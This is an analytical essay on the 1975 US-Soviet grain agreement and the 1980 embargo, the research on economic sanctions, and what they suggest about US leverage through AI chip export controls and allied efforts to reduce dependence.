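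The United States and the Soviet Union signed the grain agreement on 20 October 1975, and President Ford lifted the suspension of grain sales the same day. In his *Statement on the United States-Soviet Union Agreement on Grain Sales* (1975), Ford valued the promised purchases at $1 billion a year. The agreement ran for five years from October 1976. The Soviets had to buy at least 6 million tonnes of wheat and corn a year and could buy 2 million more without asking.

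In return, the US government promised in Article II that it "shall not exercise any discretionary authority" under its law to control exports of this grain. Private companies still had to make the sales, at the market price, and the government would only help and encourage them. The United States could also reduce the quantity if its total grain supply fell below 225 million tonnes.

### What Carter stopped and what he let through

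After a bad harvest in 1979, the Soviets asked for far more than 8 million tonnes, and in October American officials approved 25 million for the year ending in September 1980. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On 4 January Carter stopped the 17 million tonnes above the guaranteed 8 million and let the rest go ahead. According to GAO, the government allowed those sales to comply with Article II. Carter later approved another 8 million tonnes for the agreement's final year.

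The Soviets therefore still received the grain that the United States had promised in writing not to block, but not the grain that officials had only approved. Many of the cancelled sales were already under contract. The US government bought contracts for 13.1 million tonnes from the American exporters, at a gross cost of $2.2 billion, but the Soviet buyers received none of this grain.

American officials asked the other big exporters not to replace the embargoed grain. Argentina refused. Australia, Canada and the European Community promised to keep to "traditional or historic levels", which in practice allowed sales that matched or exceeded those of any earlier year. The CIA's *USSR* (1981), a declassified intelligence assessment, compares the agency's pre-embargo forecast of Soviet grain imports with actual imports.

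| Supplier | Expected, million tonnes | Estimated actual, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| European Community | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Others, including diverted American grain | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Total | 36.0 | 27.6 |

GAO's own table gives a slightly lower figure for American wheat and corn, 7.6 million tonnes. By the CIA's figures, a two-thirds cut in American sales reduced total Soviet imports by less than a quarter.

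The effect on Soviet meat supplies was smaller still. The missing grain was about 8 percent of what was available for animal feed, enough to produce 650,000 tonnes of pork. But the Soviets ran down their stocks, so the grain they fed to livestock fell by only 2 percent. Meat output fell by 3 percent in 1980, to 15.1 million tonnes. Before the embargo, the CIA had forecast no fall, although the poor harvest of 1979 would have made growth unlikely anyway.

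The Soviets paid premium prices for replacement grain and needed about twice as many ships to carry the same amount from Argentina's shallow ports. Congestion in Soviet ports then limited how much grain the country could import from any supplier.

### The agreement of 1983

President Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981. Two years later, he proposed a new agreement to "reaffirm our reliability as a supplier of grain" (Reagan Library, 1983). By then the world had too much wheat, and the Soviets had signed agreements with Canada, Argentina, Brazil and Hungary.

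| Term | 1975 agreement | 1983 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum yearly purchase | 6 million tonnes | 9 million tonnes |
| Further purchases without consultation | 2 million tonnes | 3 million tonnes |
| Escape clause for the United States | If its grain supply fell below 225 million tonnes | None |
| Price | Market price | Market price |

The Soviets had objected that the escape clause released the United States from its commitment when its supplies were low but did not release them from theirs when their own harvest was good, and they succeeded in having it removed. A White House staff paper at the Reagan Library had advised against major guarantees beyond Article II, so the stronger assurance came mostly from the larger quantities and the removal of the clause.

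Congress also made agricultural embargoes harder to impose. A 1981 law required large payments to farmers after certain embargoes, and a 1982 law protected export contracts for delivery within 270 days, except during a war or a declared national emergency.

After that, the buyer fell short. The Soviets had to buy at least 4 million tonnes of wheat a year but bought 2.9 million in the second year and under 0.2 million in the third. They interpreted "market price" as the world price, which was lower than the American price. GAO calls the agreements "in essence voluntary and unenforceable".

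### Whether food power failed

The Soviet army stayed in Afghanistan until 1989, and Johnson's pressure didn't stop India from criticizing the war in Vietnam. Paarlberg concludes that the difficulties in both cases strengthened the existing trend against using grain trade for foreign policy. USDA found in a 1986 study that the 1980 embargo changed who traded with whom but barely changed total world trade, because the Soviets replaced American grain with grain from other sources. The American share of Soviet wheat imports fell from 57 percent in the year to June 1979 to 19 percent two years later, and it didn't recover until 1988. GAO notes that other causes, including the European Community's protectionism, contributed to the decline.

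A 1975 magazine article, *U.S. Food Power*, predicted some of this. It argued that the United States had less room to use food as leverage than oil producers had to use oil, because rich countries could eat less, starving a poor country would bring moral condemnation, and American farmers could vote against the politicians responsible.

Others thought the embargo had worked better than its critics admitted. The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* (1981) argued this, although it put the replaced grain at about 15 million tonnes, far above the CIA's estimate. Its figure was higher partly because it included grain that the Soviets stopped exporting to Eastern Europe. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981) blamed Carter for weakening the embargo by delivering the 8 million tonnes. He could have done more damage by breaking the agreement,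 though other exporters would probably have replaced some of that grain too. *The Economics of Export Embargoes* (1987) adds that an embargo's success depends on how long people expect it to last, and this one ended after 15 months.

Separating the demands by subject makes both views easier to reconcile. American pressure worked fairly well when the demands were about grain. The Soviets limited their purchases in 1974 and signed an agreement in 1975, and India put more effort into farming. Pressure failed when Washington wanted a government to change its position on a war. Buying grain in a more orderly way required little sacrifice from the Soviets, whereas leaving Afghanistan would have meant giving up a policy they considered vital.

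### Would a written guarantee of chips hold?

The 1980 episode is the best historical evidence that a written assurance of supply can survive a serious crisis between the two governments, but it is a single case. The promise was also easy to keep, since American farmers wanted the sales and the guaranteed grain was less than a third of what officials had approved.

Article II also limited only the government's discretion under existing law. Congress could still pass a new law, which is how India lost the nuclear fuel it had been promised for Tarapur.

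No state has a public promise for chips like the one in Article II. An export licence such as Humain's is more like the October 1979 approval than the Article II guarantee. A buyer that wants such a guarantee should ask Washington to give up its discretion to refuse or revoke licences for a stated quantity of chips.

Such a promise would be worth more to a buyer of chips than it was to the Soviets, because other sellers could replace so little of the lost supply. Suppose a state expects 36,000 accelerators in a year, all of them American, and has a guarantee for 8,000. If Washington stops the rest, the state's imports fall by 78 percent, compared with 23 percent for Soviet grain imports. Argentina's harvest came in three months after Carter's announcement, but a new chip factory would take years to build. The state could, however, keep using the accelerators it already had, while the Soviets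 needed a steady supply of feed for their cattle.

For the same reasons, the United States would find the promise harder to make. It would be giving up more leverage, because refusing chips hurts a buyer more than refusing grain did. Withholding chips during a shortage would also do less harm at home than the grain embargo did, when Carter had a surplus to dispose of and angry farmers to compensate.

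Military use is the larger obstacle. Carter meant the embargo to worsen the Soviet diet, and nobody thought the guaranteed 8 million tonnes would help the Soviet army much in Afghanistan. A cluster of accelerators could help an armed force directly, and inspectors would struggle to rule that out. If a partner became an enemy, an American president would be under great pressure to stop even the guaranteed shipments. American law already reflects this difference. The contract protection that Congress added to general export law in the 1980s covered only foreign policy controls, whereas Washington justifies its chip controls mainly on national security grounds.

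A guarantee is therefore most likely to hold if it covers a modest quantity for an ally's hospitals and other civilian services. It would need more careful wording than the grain agreements. Under a promise not to block sales at the "market price", a small state would still have to bid against Google, so the state would also need a reserved place in Nvidia's production, which only Nvidia can sell. The United States would also insist on a security exception. The 1975 exception depended on a number, 225 million tonnes, that the Soviets could check. If the exception for chips were simply for "national security", Washington could invoke it as easily as it stopped foreigners from using Fable 5.

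## Whether control over compute changes what other states do

A written guarantee of chips would limit how the United States could use its control over supply. How much Washington would give up by signing one depends on what that control achieves. Leverage is the ability to affect what another state does, or is able to do, by controlling something it needs. A supplier of compute can use it for three purposes:

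- to deny a rival the ability to train or run the AI systems it wants
- to change a government's behaviour, by threatening to withhold compute until it drops a policy
- to reward states that take the supplier's side, by giving them better access

So far the United States has had the most success with denying access to compute, which has slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. A few states have changed their policies to get chips, but mostly policies directly related to chips.

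### How dependence gives a state power

In the classic account, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade makes a state more powerful in two ways. Imports can strengthen it directly, for instance by supplying its army. Trade also gives it influence over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's, so Germany could have ended the trade with little harm to itself. Germany's influence depended on how much Bulgaria gained from the trade, and on how slow and painful it would be to find other partners.

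According to Harvard's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. However, a measure of total trade can miss a chokepoint, because chips may be a small share of a country's imports and still be impossible to get anywhere else.

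Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how such chokepoints arise. Companies build hubs because hubs are efficient, and newcomers join the ones others already use. SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

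The state needs legal or physical control of the hub, and laws and agencies that can use it. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries' governments have to cooperate. SWIFT is based in Belgium, for example, so cutting off Iranian banks in 2012 required a European law. Farrell and Newman exclude commodity markets with many suppliers from their argument. This is consistent with how easily buyers found other oil in 1973 and other grain in 1980.

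The United States meets these conditions for compute better than any other state, though it needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation. It is also gaining a panopticon, or the ability to monitor others' chips. G42's monitoring system would let American officials see who uses the company's chips, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised locations.

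Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them, rather than a network. This makes hosted models a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT, because a ministry can switch models whatever anyone else does, while a bank that leaves SWIFT on its own can't send messages to the banks that stay. Chip buyers are stuck because hardly anyone else can make the chips.

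### When a threat should work

These accounts suggest four conditions for leverage. Losing supply must hurt the buyer, and finding a substitute must take a long time. The supplier must be able to bear its own losses from stopping sales. The buyer must also believe that the supplier will cut it off if it refuses and keep supplying it if it gives way.

Suppose a cut-off costs the buyer L a month and a substitute takes T months to find. The buyer expects a cut-off with probability p if it refuses the demand, so refusing costs it p × L × T on average. If it gives way, it pays C, the cost of changing its policy. The supplier then keeps its promise with probability q, so the buyer still faces an expected loss of (1 − q) × L × T. Giving way is the cheaper choice only if

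(p + q − 1) × L × T > C.

Suppose a cut-off would cost a buyer $10 million a month for 24 months, or $240 million in total. If the buyer sees an 80% chance of being cut off if it refuses a demand and a 10% chance if it complies, it should accept any demand that costs it less than $168 million. If the chance of being cut off despite complying rises to 50%, the limit drops to $72 million, even though the threat is just as credible. A supplier that cuts off cooperative partners therefore weakens its own threats. A threat is also less credible if carrying it out would ruin the supplier, but in the chip shortage of 2026 the supplier's losses from a cut-off are small.

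### What studies of sanctions have found

There are too few cases to calculate a success rate for control over compute, but researchers have studied economic sanctions for decades. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 episodes from 1914 to 2000. It counts these as 204 cases because some episodes involved more than one goal or phase.

| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
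|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, including democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a state's military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

The overall figure depends on how they defined success. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case in which the state got everything it wanted (4) with little help from sanctions (2) scored 8 and counted as a failure.

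*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) argued that this was far too generous. Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition, which covered 115 cases up to 1990, and accepted only five. He judged that the direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of the others, that there was no evidence the target had made the concession in eight, that six weren't economic sanctions, and that three were unclear. That reduces the success rate from 34 percent to about 4 percent.

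Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, debated Pape in the same journal a year later. His contribution was titled *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the dispute is about whether sanctions deserve credit when military force was also used. Hufbauer and colleagues argue that sanctions were often a necessary part of a campaign that relied mainly on force. The political scientist David Baldwin explored the possibility that policymakers and scholars are talking about different things. A policymaker may reasonably choose a tool that usually fails if the alternatives are worse.

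Pape's stricter test is the better one for judging what control over compute achieves by itself. He may still have underestimated the success rate, because governments that give way quietly, before anyone announces a threat, rarely appear in such data. The more detailed results should also be treated with caution, because *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (Drury, 1998) reanalysed the earlier data and found statistical problems serious enough to affect the book's policy advice.

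The 2007 edition reports that sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases between states that had been on cordial terms, but in only 19 percent between antagonists. Most of the successes against antagonists also involved force or the threat of it. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* explains that allies expect fewer future conflicts with each other, so they worry less that one concession will invite more demands. Its examples include American financial pressure on Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis, and pressure on allies in the 1970s to give up nuclear weapons programmes.

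Compute should therefore give the United States more influence over South Korea than over China, and more over data-centre rules than over a war. But Hufbauer and colleagues mostly measured attempts to change a government's policy. Pape uses a separate term, "strategic embargo", for withholding critical goods to delay a rival's military progress. American chip controls on China are mainly a strategic embargo, so they can succeed even if Beijing concedes nothing.

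### How far the controls have held China back

The controls have clearly limited China's hardware. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and that its best chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300.

Huawei lags by about four years mainly because the controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Chinese factories can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC can. Huawei plans to compensate by linking up to 8,192 chips into one system, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, but communication slows down across that many chips. It also plans to stack layers of circuitry, but its AI chips won't have stacked layers until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly intends to introduce them in 2028.

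Chinese developers can nevertheless train large models on domestic chips. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. In June the delivery company Meituan finished training a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those were also 910Cs, RAND's comparison suggests they matched the computing power of about 17,000 Nvidia B200s, which would make a large cluster but one far smaller than the largest American ones. Yan Junjie, who founded the developer MiniMax, called the lack of compute the biggest constraint on his company's latest model and gave the model 50 points out of 100.

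Until November 2026, the best Chinese models were much closer to the best American models than Chinese chips were to American chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the gap between the models at three to six months and attributes its small size to smuggled American chips, American chips rented abroad, and distillation from American models.

Sources disagree about how much distillation helped narrow the gap. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's view also suits the US government, which wants to defend its chip controls.

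In November the US government restricted large-scale renting of compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports delays to GLM-5.5, Z.AI's next flagship model. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

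Longer intervals between releases would widen the gap even if each new Moonshot model were as good, relative to its American rivals, as the last. The company's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. The longer interval therefore adds three months to the average gap, which is enough to explain much of the increase to nine months reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

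These are mostly forecasts published within ten days of the new rule taking effect. Nobody can yet separate the rule's effect from the effect of the companies' own defences. Developers that are running late also have a reason to blame Washington. The headline of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* overstates this evidence, since a nine-month gap would still leave China with better models than the United States had a year earlier.

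Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued in April that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, better methods save compute, and spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. The comparison between chips and models partly supports this, since China's four-year lag in hardware became a lag of months in models. But two of the three sources that Parekh lists were still American hardware, so China had found ways to use that hardware despite the controls but had not replaced it. The compute shortage also limits how many people Chinese companies can serve, which a comparison of their best models doesn't measure.

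The controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Analysts expect a near-complete switch to domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Chinese companies could still have too few chips even if they bought 90 percent of them at home. Investors expect the switch to continue, and shares in the suppliers of Huawei's AI chips rose after the November rule, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

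Company revenue is less useful as evidence. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, a Global Times article (Zhang, 2026), credits the export controls with speeding up self-sufficiency and reports that the memory maker CXMT's quarterly revenue rose 613 percent in a year. But CXMT's president attributed the rise partly to higher prices in the worldwide memory shortage, which would have helped the company even without the controls.

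### Governments that changed policy to get chips

Malaysia is one of the clearest cases. In July 2025, after reports that Washington planned to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export or trans-ship American AI chips. It was also negotiating over American tariffs, so chips weren't its only reason. Malaysia gave up little by requiring permits, since smuggling brings the country few benefits. Sixteen months later, the United States put Malaysia on its licence list anyway. Washington may have had good grounds if the permits weren't stopping diversion. But other governments saw a partner tighten its rules and still lose its easy access, and that lowers q in the formula above.

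The Gulf companies' break with Huawei was similarly cheap, and the UAE had its own reasons to help against Iran.

China's case is harder to interpret. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. The same month, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms companies need. In July the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as part of a deal on magnets. By that account, China changed its policy in exchange for chips, but it had imposed the magnet restrictions during that spring's tariff dispute, and the United States lifted other export restrictions as well. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. It seems more likely that China used minerals to win concessions than that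 the United States used chips to win magnets.

No well-documented case yet shows a government reversing a major policy mainly to get compute. Governments have made concessions on smuggling, Chinese equipment and security standards, where they give up little by complying. Similarly, when the United States used grain as leverage, its pressure worked better on farming and purchases than on wars. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from the sanctions studies.

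Rewards have a different weakness, which is that a state that would have sided with Washington anyway can collect them without changing its behavior. Each generous exemption also means Washington must offer more in the next one, because other partners ask for the same terms.

### What allies did after June 2026

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June gave allied governments a strong reason to reduce their dependence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. France's plan to replace Palantir was one of the few concrete steps that followed. In September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, visited Europe. *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) links the visit to middle powers' efforts to find a way around American control.

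Most of the formal steps allies took were toward closer cooperation with the United States. Several European governments joined Pax Silica while the June order was in force or soon after, and four allies whose citizens the order had cut off signed the coalition's second declaration in November. France had not signed in its own right by August. No allied government has announced that it will stop buying American accelerators.

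CNAS recorded that governments were building more domestic data centres, but the increase came in the first half of the year, too early for the order to explain it. Six months is also too short to judge how governments responded, because one that decided in July to build a data centre would still be looking for chips and a grid connection.

A new data centre can give a country more compute while making it more dependent on others. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring sovereignty as the share of a country's compute that comes from sources it controls. If a country has 20 units of compute, half from its own sources, and adds 30 units controlled by a foreign company, it has two and a half times as much compute, but its sovereign share falls from 50 to 20 percent.

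France's decision to leave Palantir suggests that governments will first leave the foreign suppliers they can replace at home. They can find a domestic supplier of data-analysis software, but not a domestic alternative to Nvidia.

### Galileo and the cost of doubt

Satellite navigation gives a longer record of how allies respond to dependence. When President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, his administration said it had no intention of using them again. EU governments still approved Galileo in March 2002, despite the Pentagon's objections that its signals might interfere with military GPS. In 2007 the Pentagon decided that its next generation of satellites wouldn't be able to add the errors at all. Neither assurance ruled out denying GPS in a particular region during a war.

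Woodward and Rogoyski count Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou as duplicates built for the same reason, and put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars. They think assurances are even less credible for AI, because the private companies that supply it have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. Doubt about American intentions was certainly a motive for Galileo, but European governments also wanted contracts for their space companies and a share of the market for navigation equipment. They might have built something like it even if they had trusted Washington completely.

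Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, more than 14 years after approval, and had cost around €10 billion by then. Europe also kept using GPS. Most modern phones use both systems, so when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, they could continue with GPS. Galileo gave Europe a backup, which meant the United States could no longer leave European users without navigation by switching off its own signal.

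Joining a shared system also creates dependence, as Britain found with Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Britain had helped pay for it, but on leaving the EU lost access to the encrypted signal meant for governments and armed forces. It began planning its own satellites in 2018 but dropped the plan in 2020. A state that joins a shared AI facility should settle in advance what happens to its access if it leaves.

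Chips would be much harder to duplicate than GPS. Europe already had rockets, satellite makers and atomic clocks, and a navigation satellite works for a decade or more. A European rival to Nvidia would need factories that Europe doesn't have, and it would have to release a new product every year or two just to avoid falling further behind.

### Does using leverage destroy it?

Woodward and Rogoyski write that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it", and the abstract of Farrell and Newman's paper refers to the "potential overuse" of these tools. Hirschman gave a reason to expect exit in *Beyond Asymmetry*, his 1978 critique of his own earlier work. A dominant state divides its attention among many partners, while a dependent state concentrates on escaping its dependence. In 1945 he had assumed that unequal trade would produce lasting power, overlooking how hard the weaker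 side would work to end it.

A state that tries to replace the AI services it could lose may find the substitute too expensive, but whether it is worth the money depends on how likely the state thinks a cut-off is. Suppose losing its AI services for a year would cost a small state $500 million. A reserve of 1,000 accelerators running open-weight models might halve that loss and cost $20 million a year, including staff and electricity. The reserve pays for itself if the state thinks the chance of a cut-off in any year is above 8 percent. One or two more withdrawals like June's could easily persuade a cautious finance ministry that the chance is that high.

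A domestic chip industry is much harder to justify. If it cost $10 billion a year and prevented the whole $500 million loss, 20 such states would have to share it, all certain of a cut-off every year, just to break even. These figures are illustrative, but changing either figure by a factor of five would still leave a single small state losing money. China has gone ahead because it is far larger, already faces a cut-off and wants chips for its armed forces, but Huawei will probably still be four years behind in 2030.

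Each argument is therefore right about a different part of the supply. Washington can withdraw hosted models faster than anything else it supplies, but users can replace them within months at moderate cost. If Washington keeps using that power against allies, they will probably build fallbacks that make a sudden withdrawal much less harmful. It would still keep its control over new chips for a decade or more.
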